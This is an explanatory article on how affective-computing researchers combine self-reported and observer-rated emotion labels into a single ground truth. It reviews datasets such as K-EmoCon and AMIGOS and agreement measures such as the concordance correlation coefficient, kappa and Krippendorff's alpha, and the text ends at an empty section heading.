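# Combining self-reports and observer ratings of emotion into one ground-truth label

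## What is an emotion label, and who supplies it?

An emotion label is a word or number, such as "sad" or 4 out of 5 for pleasantness, that someone attaches to a recording of a person to describe that person's emotion. Researchers in affective computing, the branch of computer science that tries to recognise and respond to human emotion, need many such labels. They train models to predict the labels from faces, voices, text or body signals, and score the models by how closely the predictions match the labels. Many datasets include labels from several people for each recording. These people often disagree, and researchers usually combine their labels into one value and treat it as correct.

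*K-EmoCon, a Multimodal Sensor Dataset for Continuous Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conversations* (Park, Cha and colleagues, 2020) describes recordings of 32 students at the Korean university KAIST, who debated in pairs for about ten minutes whether to accept Yemeni refugees on the island of Jeju. After a 15-minute break, each student watched the footage and rated their own emotions and their partner's at five-second intervals. Five outside raters later did the same from the recordings. Each five seconds of a student speaking therefore has seven sets of ratings. These can differ even if everyone followed the instructions, because the speaker was recalling a feeling while the other six were judging someone else.

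### Felt, perceived and intended emotion

Felt emotion is what a person reports experiencing, and in the debate only the speaker can supply it. Perceived emotion is what an observer judges the person to be feeling or showing. In K-EmoCon, both the debate partner and outside raters supply it. Park and colleagues kept these two sources separate because the partner knew first-hand what had provoked a reaction and the outside raters did not.

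An intended-emotion label records the emotion that an actor or speaker meant, or was told, to convey. K-EmoCon has no such labels because nobody told the debaters to convey a particular emotion, but acted datasets do. For Emozionalmente, an Italian collection of 6,902 short recordings, 431 speakers each acted emotions on request, and five listeners per recording then chose the emotion they heard. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) compares the requested emotions with the listeners' choices. Individual listeners chose the requested emotion 66.4% of the time, and the most common answer among the five matched it for 79.1% of recordings. A mismatch does not show whether the speaker acted the emotion badly or the listener misheard a good performance. Neither label records what the speaker felt, since someone asked to sound frightened may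 be enjoying the task. Giordano and colleagues treat the requested emotion, the listeners' judgement and the speaker's own report as observations of different constructs, meaning different attributes that a researcher wants to measure.

Some researchers write "expressed" for intended emotion, "experienced" for felt emotion or "observed" for perceived emotion. These synonyms cause little trouble, but "felt" can refer to different people's emotions. Sekiavandi, Dixen and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Face-to-Face Emotion Communication*, showed clips of actors to 73 participants and asked them to rate both the emotion in the clip and their own response to it. Their "felt emotion" is the viewer's, whereas in K-EmoCon it is that of the person on the screen, so the two datasets' "felt" labels are not interchangeable even though both are self-reports.

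Affective computing has mostly used observers' labels, largely for practical reasons. According to *The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025), hiring outside annotators is easier than collecting self-reports, and many annotators can label the same stretch of video to dilute any one person's subjectivity. Self-reports don't allow this, because only the person whose emotion is being labeled can give one.

### Categories, scales and traces

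A rater can answer by choosing one category from a fixed list. One of the lists in K-EmoCon offered boredom, confusion, delight, engaged concentration, frustration, surprise and "none". Categories are easy to understand but coarse. Kossaifi, Walecki and colleagues (2019) built *SEWA DB*, a dataset of 398 people from six cultures who watched and discussed adverts. They objected that a handful of categories gives only a very limited description of a complex inner state, and that whether an expression stems from sadness or boredom can be a matter of interpretation.

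The main alternative is to rate emotion on two numerical scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the state is, and arousal (also called activation) is how calm or excited it is. K-EmoCon used five steps for each, with 3 as neutral, while Sekiavandi and colleagues used nine. These scales can describe a state that a list of emotions has no word for. But anger and fear, which categories keep separate, can get the same ratings because both are unpleasant and excited.

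A single valence scale also forces pleasant and unpleasant feelings to trade off against each other, although people sometimes have both at once, as in nostalgia. Fayn, Willemsen and colleagues (2021) warned in *Full throttle* that a person with mixed feelings may report "neutral", so the researcher cannot tell strong mixed feelings from no feeling. Their method uses two sliders on an off-the-shelf flight-simulator controller, one for each hand, so that a person can report two states separately.

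Labels also differ in how finely they divide time. Sekiavandi and colleagues collected one set of ratings after each clip, and Park and colleagues collected one for every five seconds. For SEWA, Kossaifi and colleagues collected continuous traces. Annotators pushed and pulled a joystick while a recording played, and software stored its position about 66 times a second. To avoid overloading the annotators, they had them rate valence, arousal and liking in separate passes, and repeated each pass with the sound only, the picture only, and both together. Five annotators from the same culture as the person on screen rated each recording. Annotators move the joystick slightly after the expression they are responding to, and this delay differs between annotators and drifts within a session, so two annotators who agree can still produce traces that don't line up in time.

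A rating of a whole clip avoids the lag but cannot show when an emotion began, how sharply it rose or how long it lasted. It may also differ from the average of the moment-by-moment ratings. Under the peak-end rule, a finding from psychology that Fayn and colleagues set out to test with their sliders, the most intense moment and the final one best predict the rating a person gives afterwards. A clip with a delightful ending could therefore get a high rating even if most of it was dull.

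### When people report their own emotion

Researchers who collect self-reports must decide when to ask for them, a question that observers' ratings do not raise. Some ask people to report while the emotion is happening or very soon after. In experience sampling, for example, a phone prompts people several times a day to record how they feel. Other researchers ask later and rely on memory. Later reports have well-documented weaknesses, which Dudzik and Broekens (2023) review in *A Valid Self-Report is Never Late, Nor is it Early*. People quickly forget details and unknowingly reshape a remembered feeling to fit what they believe now. Immediate reporting can interrupt what the person is doing; a debater, for example, would struggle to argue about refugee policy while working a rating dial.

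K-EmoCon uses a common compromise, in which people rate their feelings afterwards with a recording to help them remember. The students watched their own faces as an observer would, and Park and colleagues acknowledged that this could distort a report of felt emotion. The experimenters therefore told the students explicitly to report what they had felt, not what they saw on their faces. They also had footage from head-mounted cameras, which was closer to what each student had seen during the debate, but they judged that it held too little information to support accurate recall.

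Dudzik and Broekens worry that a report can also come too early. According to appraisal theories of emotion, a person's feeling about an event develops as they evaluate it, from a quick check of whether anything has changed to slower judgements about goals and social norms. Someone who has to report at once may describe a reaction that is still changing. Their argument is theoretical, and they say that nobody yet knows how the two effects change over time. If they are right, an immediate report and a delayed one can differ even when the person's memory is perfect.

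### "Gold standard" and "ground truth"

In machine learning, ground truth is the label that researchers treat as correct when they train or score a model. The term suits a label such as "cat" for a photograph, because people can check whether the photograph shows a cat. For emotion, some dataset makers instead write "gold standard", meaning a label produced by a stated procedure, without claiming that it is the truth. Kossaifi and colleagues explain that "there does not exist a truth on a subjective feeling such as emotion", but later in the same paper they describe combining the annotators' joystick traces into one "ground-truth".

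Writers can also use the newer term, "gold standard", with more confidence than its definition allows. *The OMG-Emotion Behavior Dataset* (2018) uses it for a weighted average of valence and arousal ratings from at least five annotators. The paper describes this average as trustworthy and truly representative of each annotator's view, but when annotators disagree, an average cannot represent each of their views in any ordinary sense.

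Other researchers think there is a truth but observers are the wrong people to ask. *Measuring Emotions in the COVID-19 Real World Worry Dataset* (2020) calls third-party labels a "pseudo" ground truth, on the grounds that emotion detection is meant to learn whether the author of a tweet felt pessimistic, not whether the tweet has a pessimistic tone. Its strictest remedy is an experiment that randomly gives some people a good experience and others a bad one, with self-reports as a workable substitute. Even the experiment would establish only what happened to people, not how they felt, since someone can be in a bad mood during a good experience. Park and colleagues are more cautious than either camp, writing that "there may not be a ground truth for emotions" because the process that produces an emotion is hidden even from the person having it.

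### Measures of agreement

Researchers need to measure how well the raters agree, whatever they call the final label. Five statistics are common, and their values can differ widely for the same ratings.

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of ratings follow a straight line. It ignores differences in level and spread, so it is high whenever two raters go up and down together. Vallejos (2026), in *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables*, stresses that this is not agreement, which requires the two raters to give the same numbers. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which the statistician Lin introduced in 1989, takes account of this:

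CCC = 2 × covariance(X, Y) / [variance(X) + variance(Y) + (mean of X − mean of Y)²]

The concordance correlation coefficient equals the Pearson correlation multiplied by a factor that drops below 1 when the two sets of ratings differ in mean or spread.

Suppose a speaker rates five moments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for valence on a nine-point scale, and an observer rates the same moments 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The observer's ratings are always two points higher, so the Pearson correlation is 1. Each set has a variance of 2 (dividing by the number of ratings), the covariance is also 2, and the means are 3 and 5. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) is therefore 2 × 2 / (2 + 2 + 4), or 0.5. A difference in spread also lowers the CCC. If the observer had answered 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, with the same average as the speaker but a narrower range, the Pearson correlation would still be 1 but the CCC would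 be 0.8.

Which figure is fairer depends on why the two ratings differ by two points. The observer may have thought the speaker was happier than the speaker reported, or may use higher numbers for everything.

For categorical labels, Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. The correction matters a lot when one answer dominates. Two raters who each pick "neutral" at random for 90% of clips will agree on 82% of them, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5.

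Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with categories, ranks or numbers, and with missing ratings. Before computing it for K-EmoCon, Park and colleagues subtracted each rater's most frequent answer on a scale from all of that rater's answers on that scale, because one person's "2" for cheerfulness might be another's "4". Their alphas, which were still generally low, therefore measure agreement about changes in emotion, not about its level.

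The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the people or clips being rated, rather than from differences between raters. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, by ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, describes its several versions. If one rater always scores higher than another, an "agreement" ICC counts that difference as error, while a "consistency" ICC does not. For the speaker and observer two points apart, the consistency ICC is 1 and the agreement ICC is about 0.56. An ICC can also describe either a single rating or an average. If single ratings have an ICC of 0.5, the average of five has an ICC of 0.83, although the five raters agree with one another no better than before. Ten Hove and colleagues point out that the choice of coefficient alone can change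 the assessed reliability of one dataset from poor to almost perfect. A reported "reliability of 0.8" therefore means little unless the reader knows which coefficient was used.

### Reliability and validity

All five measures concern reliability, which is how consistently a procedure gives the same result. Validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. If all five outside raters mark the debater as calm but the debater reports having been terrified, the panel is perfectly reliable, and its label may be a valid measure of how the debater came across. But if the debater's report is accurate, the label is wrong as a measure of felt emotion, and adding five more raters of the same kind would not correct it. Giordano and colleagues make the same point about their listeners, who could agree perfectly and still be answering a different question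 from the one in the instructions to the speaker.

Reliability limits validity. If raters' answers are mostly noise, their ratings cannot closely track felt emotion or anything else. Agreement is therefore worth checking, which is easy to do with a panel of observers.

Self-reports are harder to test in this way because no second person had the feeling, so a researcher has to ask the same person twice. Fayn and colleagues cite a study by Schubert in which listeners gave strongly consistent ratings when they rated the same music again, though most of them had substantial musical experience and the pieces were all Romantic orchestral works. Consistent reports can still be inaccurate, since a person can misdescribe a feeling in the same way both times.

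## How far do self-reports and observers disagree?

Researchers measure the disagreement by having the person in a recording and several observers label the person's emotions. They then compare how well the person agrees with the observers and how well the observers agree with one another. Both figures matter because observers who disagree with one another cannot all agree with the person.

In most of the studies below, people agree less with observers about their own emotions than observers agree with one another. Agreement between people and observers is almost as high as agreement among observers when actors rate how pleasant their own performances were, but about two thirds lower when people label their own messages to a helpdesk.

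### Gamers and actors

An early comparison, *Assessing agreement of observer- and self-annotations in spontaneous multimodal emotion data* (Truong, Neerincx and van Leeuwen, 2008), recorded the voices and faces of people playing a multiplayer video game, along with the game itself, and had the players rate their own valence and arousal. Observers rated a small part of the same material in four conditions: sound only, picture only, both, and both with the context. Their agreement with one another ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 on rescaled ratings and usually improved when they had more than one channel. The players' average agreement with the observers was somewhat lower. The gap was modest, but the observers' agreement with one another was also modest, so there was little room for a large gap.

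In the same year, Busso and Narayanan's *The expression and perception of emotions* tested a common assumption in speech research, that the emotion listeners perceive is a good approximation of the one the speaker intended. They used IEMOCAP, a University of Southern California collection of conversations between pairs of performers. Seven of the performers were professional actors and three were drama students. Six of the ten also labelled their own improvised conversations, using the same software, lists and scales as the outside raters. Both groups watched the turns in order, so they knew what had been said before.

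In an earlier analysis of the same recordings, the actors' labels matched the outside raters' majority choice 60% of the time on average, while individual outside raters matched it 79% of the time. Busso and Narayanan point out that this comparison favours the outside raters, since their own votes produced the majority choice.

Busso and Narayanan's new analysis used a version of kappa for more than two raters. Three outside raters had chosen categories such as anger, happiness or frustration for each turn. Busso and Narayanan computed kappa for these raters, then again with the actor added. Kappa fell for all six actors, on average from 0.343 to 0.321. When they added outside raters one at a time in the same way, kappa rose for four of the six actors.

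The 0.02 drop in kappa from adding the actor understates how much less the outside raters agree with the actor than with one another. Three raters form three pairs, and adding the actor creates three more, so the new kappa is about halfway between the two levels of agreement. The outside raters' agreement with the actor is therefore roughly 0.30, still only slightly below the 0.34 among themselves.

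On numerical scales, the actors' scores correlated with other people's about as well as the outside raters' did. The actor and a different pair of outside raters scored each turn from 1 to 5 for valence, activation (arousal) and dominance, which runs from weak to strong. Busso and Narayanan correlated each person's scores with the average of the other two people's. The mean correlations were 0.80 for the actors and 0.79 for the outside raters on valence, 0.62 and 0.59 on activation, and 0.40 and 0.45 on dominance.

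This test could miss a real difference because it compared each outside rater with an average that included the actor's score. An actor with an unusual view would therefore lower the outside raters' correlations too. Even so, a correlation of 0.80 between the actors' scores and the average of two strangers' scores is high.

The actors and outside raters used emotion words differently. The actors chose "other" and typed in their own words, such as "irritation" or "shocked", for 9.6% of turns, compared with only 1.4% for the outside raters. When the outside raters called a turn happy, angry or excited, the actors tended to give it more neutral scores for valence and activation. The actors seem to have reserved these words for stronger emotions. Two people can therefore agree on how pleasant and excited a moment was but still name it differently.

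Busso and Narayanan assumed that the actors' labels came closer to the intended emotion than a stranger's would. The labels are weaker evidence about felt emotion, as in other acted recordings. Actors also train to make emotions visible to an audience, so observers can probably read them more easily than they can read most people.

### Film viewers and debaters

People watching a film alone have no reason to show anyone what they feel. In *AMIGOS*, Miranda-Correa, Abadi and colleagues (2017) showed 40 people 16 short film excerpts, including scenes from *Love Actually* and *Black Swan*. After each excerpt, the viewers used sliders to report how they had felt during it. Three annotators later rated valence and arousal from 20-second video clips of the viewers' faces. They saw each viewer's clips in random order and could not see the film.

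The annotators agreed closely with each other. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the raters' combined score is, was 0.98 for valence and 0.96 for arousal. Miranda-Correa and colleagues also compared each viewer's self-ratings of the 16 excerpts with the annotators' average ratings. Across viewers, the mean Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, was 0.44 for valence and only 0.15 for arousal.

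Both correlations were statistically significant, and Miranda-Correa and colleagues conclude that external annotation is a good predictor of how participants felt. That conclusion is too strong, at least for arousal, because significance means only that the true correlation is unlikely to be zero, and a correlation of 0.15 is of little use for prediction. The researchers do acknowledge that arousal is harder to judge from outside than valence.

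Random error is unlikely to account for such low figures. If the viewers and annotators were measuring exactly the same thing and differed only through random error, the expected correlation between them would be the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With a reliability of 0.96 for the annotators, a correlation of 0.15 for arousal would require the viewers' ratings to have a reliability of about 0.02, making them almost pure noise. Yet the viewers' average ratings did distinguish the excerpts chosen to be exciting from those chosen to be calm. For valence, the viewers' reliability would have to be about 0.2, which is also very low.

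The comparison is somewhat unfair to the annotators. Each viewer rated a whole excerpt once and might have given extra weight to its most intense and final moments (the peak-end rule), whereas the annotators' average weighted every clip equally.

K-EmoCon, the dataset of student debates, adds a second kind of observer, the debate partner. Park and colleagues computed Krippendorff's alpha separately for each of the 32 debaters. Agreement was generally low between debater and partner, between debater and outside raters, and between partner and outside raters.

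For arousal, the self-reports of 22 of the 32 debaters agreed better with the outside raters' ratings than with their partner's, even though the partner had been in the conversation. The difference in alpha averaged 0.145 but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.279. Park and colleagues suggest that people may perceive emotions differently from different positions, and they call for further study.

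A simpler explanation is that the outside raters may have done better because there were more of them, not because they had a better view. The comparison used the majority vote of five outside raters, which is steadier than one partner's answer. Merging the votes also hides how well the five agreed with one another, so the debaters' low agreement with them can't be compared with the raters' agreement among themselves.

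Most ratings of the debates were neutral, which can lower chance-corrected measures of agreement such as alpha. Park and colleagues also suspect that the debaters held back their emotions, since people often consider open displays of emotion undesirable in a debate.

### Authors of social-media posts

Readers of a written post usually have no voice or moving face to judge from. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recruited 123 social-media users in the United States through a crowdsourcing platform. The users uploaded screenshots of 729 posts they had written in the past year, more than half of which included images as well as text. For each of their posts, they selected every emotion they believed it expressed from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral".

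Six other people labelled each post using the same list. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed from the author in at least two of these. Li and colleagues took a majority vote within each group of three and scored it against the author's labels.

Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the annotators' labels that the author had also chosen. Recall is the share of the author's labels that the annotators found. The formula is:

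F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score is 1 when the two sets of labels match perfectly and 0 when they have nothing in common. Li and colleagues computed it for each emotion and then averaged the scores (a "macro" F1), so a rare emotion such as grief counts as much as a common one such as joy.

Annotators who resembled the post's author had an F1 score of 0.32, and those who did not had 0.28. Both groups missed most of the emotions that the posts' authors had chosen, with recall of 0.29 and 0.24. When Li and colleagues computed F1 separately for each post, the median for the dissimilar annotators was zero, which means that their majority vote included none of the author's chosen emotions in at least half of the posts in that comparison.

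Individual annotators who were demographically similar to the author had a mean F1 of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for those who were not. The difference was statistically significant, but it was tiny compared with the gap between either group's labels and the authors' own.

With 28 labels to choose from, two people may choose different labels for similar emotions, such as "joy" and "excitement". Li and colleagues therefore merged the labels into seven broad groups, such as joy, anger and sadness, and scored the annotators again. The macro F1 rose to 0.47 for similar annotators and 0.45 for dissimilar ones. Similar labels thus explain part of the disagreement, but annotators also often chose emotions quite different from the author's.

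Many of the worst mismatches involved posts with few emotional words. One author wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." and ticked love, excitement and optimism. Other authors ticked "neutral" for posts that seemed emotional to readers.

Li and colleagues also gave the screenshots and the same instructions to five language models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models' majority vote scored 0.40, higher than either group of people. Its precision was 0.38, the same as the similar annotators', but its recall was higher, at 0.50. The models therefore scored higher because they found more of the authors' emotions, which is easier for a rater who selects more labels, as the models tended to do. Similar annotators matched or beat the models on grief, sadness and curiosity. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost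 no practical difference.

All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and much more capable ones have since appeared, so the score of 0.40 is not an upper limit for language models. But a better model would still have only the post as evidence, and the post about the dove contains no clear sign of optimism.

Li and colleagues describe their subject as authors' private states, but they asked the posts' authors what each post expressed, which can differ from what the author felt. Someone can post a cheerful holiday photo on a miserable day and correctly tick "joy". The authors' labels are therefore closer to intended emotion than to felt emotion. Annotators might do even worse at identifying felt emotion, since people can leave their feelings out of a post. But the annotators answered nearly the same question as the authors, so a difference in the question cannot explain much of the disagreement.

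Some post authors may have labelled their posts carelessly. Members of the research team checked the authors' labels and flagged 9.2% as impossible to justify from the post. They kept these labels in the analysis because a label that looks wrong to a reader can still match what the author felt.

### Customers at a helpdesk

*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) compared people's labels for their own chat messages with outside annotators' labels. The 179 participants, most of them young adults, played customers with problems involving flights, online orders, travel bookings or telecoms. The researchers told them they were chatting with a computer, but student workers wrote the replies and tried to steer each conversation towards a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant ending. After 12 conversations, which took about an hour and a half, the participants labelled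 their own messages from the first one. The researchers had not told them beforehand that the study was about emotion.

Three outside annotators labelled the same 838 messages. They and the customers chose from the same ten emotions, "neutral" and an option for emotions not on the list. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 among the annotators but averaged 0.21 between a customer and an annotator. This is one of the clearest measurements of the gap between self-reports and observer ratings, because both figures use the same messages and the same statistic.

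The gap was especially clear for gratitude. The annotators agreed on it almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.96, probably because customers often wrote "thank you". But of the messages that either the customer or the annotator labelled as gratitude, only 28% got that label from both, and 56% got it from the annotator alone. Thanking a helpdesk is ordinary politeness, so many customers may not have regarded it as an emotion.

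The mismatch was even larger for desire, which annotators alone chose in 91% of cases. The pattern was reversed for admiration, fear and relief, where customers alone chose more than 70% of the labels. When customers reported relief, annotators sometimes chose gratitude instead. Overlap was highest for "neutral", at 41%.

Some of the gap may come from how Labat and colleagues chose and prepared the raters. Two of the annotators were trained students who had also written replies while posing as the computer, and the third was the paper's lead author. They may have shared labelling habits that made them agree more with one another but not with the customers. The customers had no training in the labels and were recalling a conversation from more than an hour earlier. They were also playing a role, so some may have labelled their character's emotions and others their own.

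### Young adults answering interview questions

Asking for a self-report straight away reduces memory errors. In *Affective and interpersonal expression in young adults during simulated interviews* (Zhang and Chang, 2026), people aged 18 to 23 recorded one- to two-minute spoken answers to six questions. After each answer, they reported how they had felt while giving it. They could choose pleasant or unpleasant, each with high or low arousal, or neutral. Four observers rated the emotion communicated in the same recordings. Fifty-five people answered a set of questions about work, 33 answered a broader set, and 30 answered both.

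The observers often disagreed with each other. For individual questions, the intraclass correlations for their emotion ratings ranged from about 0 to 0.60 in the work interviews and from −0.91 to 0.03 in the broader ones. A value near or below zero means that ratings of the same recording differed at least as much as ratings of different recordings. The observers' average rating is then not a useful measure of how the speakers came across, and a weak correlation with the self-reports would not show that the speakers hid their feelings. Zhang and Chang conclude that emotion ratings need better coding before researchers can study how they relate to mental health.

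### Listeners following a story

Psychologists who study empathy often find much closer agreement. In an empathic-accuracy experiment, a storyteller describes an emotional event from their own life on camera, then watches the video and continuously rates how positive or negative they felt while speaking. Viewers watch the same video and continuously rate how they think the storyteller felt. Each viewer's accuracy score is the correlation between their ratings and the storyteller's.

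*Not As Good as You Think?* (Devlin, Zaki and colleagues, 2014) used this method with 121 young adults and four videos. The stories were about a childhood ballet scholarship, a night drive through the desert, the death of a parent and a dispute with a landlord. Below each video was the question "How did this person feel while talking?" with a nine-point scale. Devlin and colleagues averaged each of the two traces over two-second periods before correlating them.

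Vilas, Reniers and Ludlow (2021), in *An Investigation of Behavioural and Self-Reported Cognitive Empathy Deficits in Adolescents*, showed 16 such videos to 59 British university students and found a mean correlation of 0.62. They cite earlier studies with values from 0.46 to 0.68. In a shorter version with adolescents, the mean was 0.57 for a comparison group, 0.53 for those with autism and 0.47 for those with behavioural difficulties. The group differences were not statistically significant.

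High correlations are easier to reach in this task because the storytellers are describing emotional events. A viewer who hears someone talk about losing a parent can guess much of what they feel without studying their face. The storytellers also rate themselves while watching their own footage, as the debaters in K-EmoCon do, which may bring their ratings closer to the viewers'.

The choice of videos also affects how much self-reports and observers disagree. Vilas and colleagues began with 113 filmed events. They dropped 30 because the storytellers rated their emotions while speaking as average or neutral, and others because the sound was poor or the speaker was not facing the camera. They also excluded storytellers who showed little emotion. The emotions in the 16 remaining videos are therefore easier to read than those in a random sample of conversation. Even among these videos, viewers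 read emotions in the positive stories better when the storyteller had rated themselves as expressive in a questionnaire, but that result is based on only eight videos.

Researchers cannot find good observers by asking people how empathic they are. In the student experiment by Vilas and colleagues, self-reported empathy explained only about 2% of the variation in accuracy. Devlin and colleagues found that people who generally felt more positive emotion also rated themselves as more empathic, but were less accurate at judging the person who described a parent's death.

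### Which figures can be compared?

The table sets out the main results. A dash means that the comparison gives no usable figure.

| Study | Who and what | Observers with one another | Self with observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Gamers; valence and arousal | 0.32 to 0.52 | Somewhat lower |
| Busso and Narayanan | Actors; emotion categories | Kappa 0.34 | Kappa 0.32 with the actor added |
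| Busso and Narayanan | Actors; valence | Correlation 0.79 (comparison average includes the actor) | Correlation 0.80 |
| Miranda-Correa and colleagues | Film viewers; valence | Cronbach's alpha 0.98 | Spearman correlation 0.44 |
| Miranda-Correa and colleagues | Film viewers; arousal | Cronbach's alpha 0.96 | Spearman correlation 0.15 |
| Park and colleagues | Debaters; several scales | – | Krippendorff's alpha generally low |
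| Li and colleagues | Authors of posts; 28 labels | – | Macro F1 0.32 (similar people), 0.28 (dissimilar people), 0.40 (models) |
| Labat and colleagues | Helpdesk customers; 12 labels | Krippendorff's alpha 0.61 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.21 |
| Zhang and Chang | Interviewees; valence and arousal | Intraclass correlation −0.91 to 0.60 | – |
| Vilas and colleagues | Storytellers; valence | – | Correlation 0.62 |

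Comparing figures within a row is usually safer than comparing them between rows, but it can still mislead. In the film study, Cronbach's alpha describes the combined score of three annotators, while the Spearman correlation compares that score with a single viewer. If the annotators were equally consistent, alphas of 0.98 and 0.96 imply correlations of about 0.94 and 0.89 between any two of them. These are fairer to compare with the Spearman correlations of 0.44 and 0.15, but the gap is still very large.

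Comparisons between rows are riskier. Li and colleagues' F1 of 0.32 does not mean closer agreement than Labat and colleagues' alpha of 0.21, because alpha corrects for chance agreement and F1 does not. Both studies also used emotion categories, so a customer who chooses only "relief" and an annotator who chooses only "gratitude" disagree completely, even though they might have given the message the same valence score.

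Agreement also depends on the number of observers. Labat and colleagues compared each customer's self-report with one annotator's ratings at a time, while Miranda-Correa and colleagues compared each viewer's self-report with the average ratings of three annotators. Averaging removes some of the annotators' random errors, which tends to raise the correlation with the self-report.

The mean correlation of 0.62 for storytellers doesn't show whether viewers' ratings were higher or lower overall than the storytellers' own. Suppose that the storyteller's and viewer's ratings both have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, but the viewer's are 1.5 points higher on average. With a correlation of 0.62, the concordance correlation coefficient would be only 0.41. If a model learned from the viewer's ratings, its predictions of the storyteller's ratings would be about 1.5 points too high on average.

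## Why do people rating the same moment give different answers?

A person rating their own emotion and a stranger rating it from a video have different evidence. The person remembers the feeling, however imperfectly, while the stranger has only a face, a voice or some words. Two strangers who watch the same video can also disagree, because they notice different things or distinguish "anger" from "disgust" differently.

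### From a feeling to an observer's label

Psychologists often describe the stranger's task with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik first developed for visual perception. In this model, people cannot directly observe what they want to judge, so they combine several unreliable cues into one judgment. *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* (Bänziger, Hosoya and Scherer, 2015) applies an extended version to the voice. The speaker's emotion first changes measurable features such as pitch, loudness and speed. A listener then forms impressions of the sound, for example that the voice is rough or unsteady, and uses some of these impressions to infer an emotion.

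Losses at different steps multiply. The main part of the lens model equation is:

accuracy ≈ Rₑ × G × Rₛ

Here Rₑ is how well the measured cues predict the speaker's emotion, Rₛ is how well the same cues predict the listener's answer, and G is the correlation between the two predictions. The full equation adds a term for information the measured cues leave out. If Rₑ is 0.7, G is 0.9 and Rₛ is 0.8, the listener's answers correlate about 0.50 with the speaker's emotion. If the speaker hides the feeling and Rₑ falls to 0.3, the correlation drops to 0.22, although the listener is as skilled as before.

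Bänziger and her co-authors tested the model on 304 recordings of German- and French-speaking actors, who expressed emotions while speaking meaningless sentences. Arousal was central to what listeners picked up. Listeners also relied heavily on how rough or unsteady a voice sounded, which the acoustic measurements explained poorly. Because the emotions were acted, these results concern what the speakers intended to express rather than what they felt.

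Two forces shape what a speaker shows, and Bänziger and colleagues call them push and pull. Push comes from inside the body. *How Psychological Stress Affects Emotional Prosody* describes, for example, how shortness of breath and tight muscles under stress can tense the speech muscles and change the voice. Pull comes from outside, for example from the expectation that a debater will stay polite. A strong pull can hide a feeling or make a speaker show one they don't have.

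Many everyday feelings may produce few cues even when nobody is hiding them. Graesser, McDaniel and colleagues (*Detection of Emotions during Learning with AutoTutor*, 2006) recorded 28 students at the University of Memphis during a 32-minute lesson with a computer tutor. Each student labelled their own recording straight afterwards. Another student labelled it a week later, and so did two research assistants trained in reading facial movements and in how tutoring conversations work. Playback paused every 20 seconds for a label, and raters could add labels in between.

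At the regular stops, the four raters' most common labels were neutral (37%), confusion (21%), flow, or absorbed interest (19%), and boredom (17%). Delight, frustration and surprise together made up less than 7%. The students' kappas with the two trained judges were only 0.11 and 0.13. Delight and frustration were more common at the moments raters had chosen for themselves, and there the kappas rose to 0.31 and 0.24. Graesser and colleagues conclude that the regular stops mostly captured subtle states that gave the judges few signs to judge from.

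Even an observable cue can fit several emotions. In an example from *Emotional expression in music*, high arousal speeds up speech in both fear and happiness. According to *Emotional Words*, it is also unclear whether the emotion words that people or programs find in a text match what the writer felt.

### Errors in self-report

Self-reports have their own errors. Robinson and Clore (2002), in *Belief and Feeling*, distinguish emotion, which people experience at a particular moment in a particular setting, from general beliefs about emotion. People reporting a current feeling can draw on the feeling itself, but those reporting later have to reconstruct it and can fill gaps in memory with beliefs such as "parties are fun" or "I'm not an anxious person".

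Robinson and Barrett (2009), in *Belief and Feeling in Self-reports of Emotion*, tested whether self-esteem, a general belief about the self, influences reports of emotion. In three studies with 69, 37 and 44 participants, they compared people's faster and slower emotion judgments and found evidence that such beliefs do affect the reports. The resulting errors can be systematic. Someone who thinks of themselves as gloomy might describe an ordinary afternoon as gloomier than it felt, and give the same answer a week later.

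People may also know what they felt but prefer not to admit it. A student bored by a tutor might report being absorbed to seem diligent. If the student had also sat up and looked attentive during the lesson, observers would probably rate the student as absorbed too. Agreement between a self-report and observer ratings therefore doesn't prove that either is right.

Reports by the same person can also conflict. In *What's In a Name*, Cang, Feng and MacLean (2021) had 20 people each place ten emotion words on a scale from relaxed to stressed, play *Inside*, a tense video game, and then review the recording twice. In the first review, participants described their feelings to an interviewer, and the researchers used each person's scale to turn these words into numbers. In the second, participants moved a joystick between relaxed and stressed as the recording played. The word and the joystick were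 on the same side of the midpoint 68.6% of the time, and their correlation was only 0.25.

If the two reviews measured the same feeling equally well and differed only through random error, even a perfect measure of that feeling would correlate only 0.5 with either review, the square root of the 0.25 correlation between them. An observer could then look inaccurate just because the self-report was noisy. The true limit is probably higher than 0.5, because the reviews also differed for reasons other than random error. A word such as "alert" always had the same number, however strongly the player felt it, and the joystick had to keep up with a moving recording. Talking to the interviewer may also have changed how players remembered the game. Cang and colleagues ask what might be lost when researchers treat repeated later reflections as ground truth.

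Watching a video of their own face, as the debaters in K-EmoCon did, puts people partly in an observer's position and may bring their ratings closer to other people's. In the tutoring study, though, students watched their own faces and still agreed little with the judges. Busso and Narayanan warn that actors rating themselves may attend to different cues than untrained listeners do. Researchers could measure the video's effect by showing some people their own face and others only what they had seen at the time.

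### Context, sound and picture

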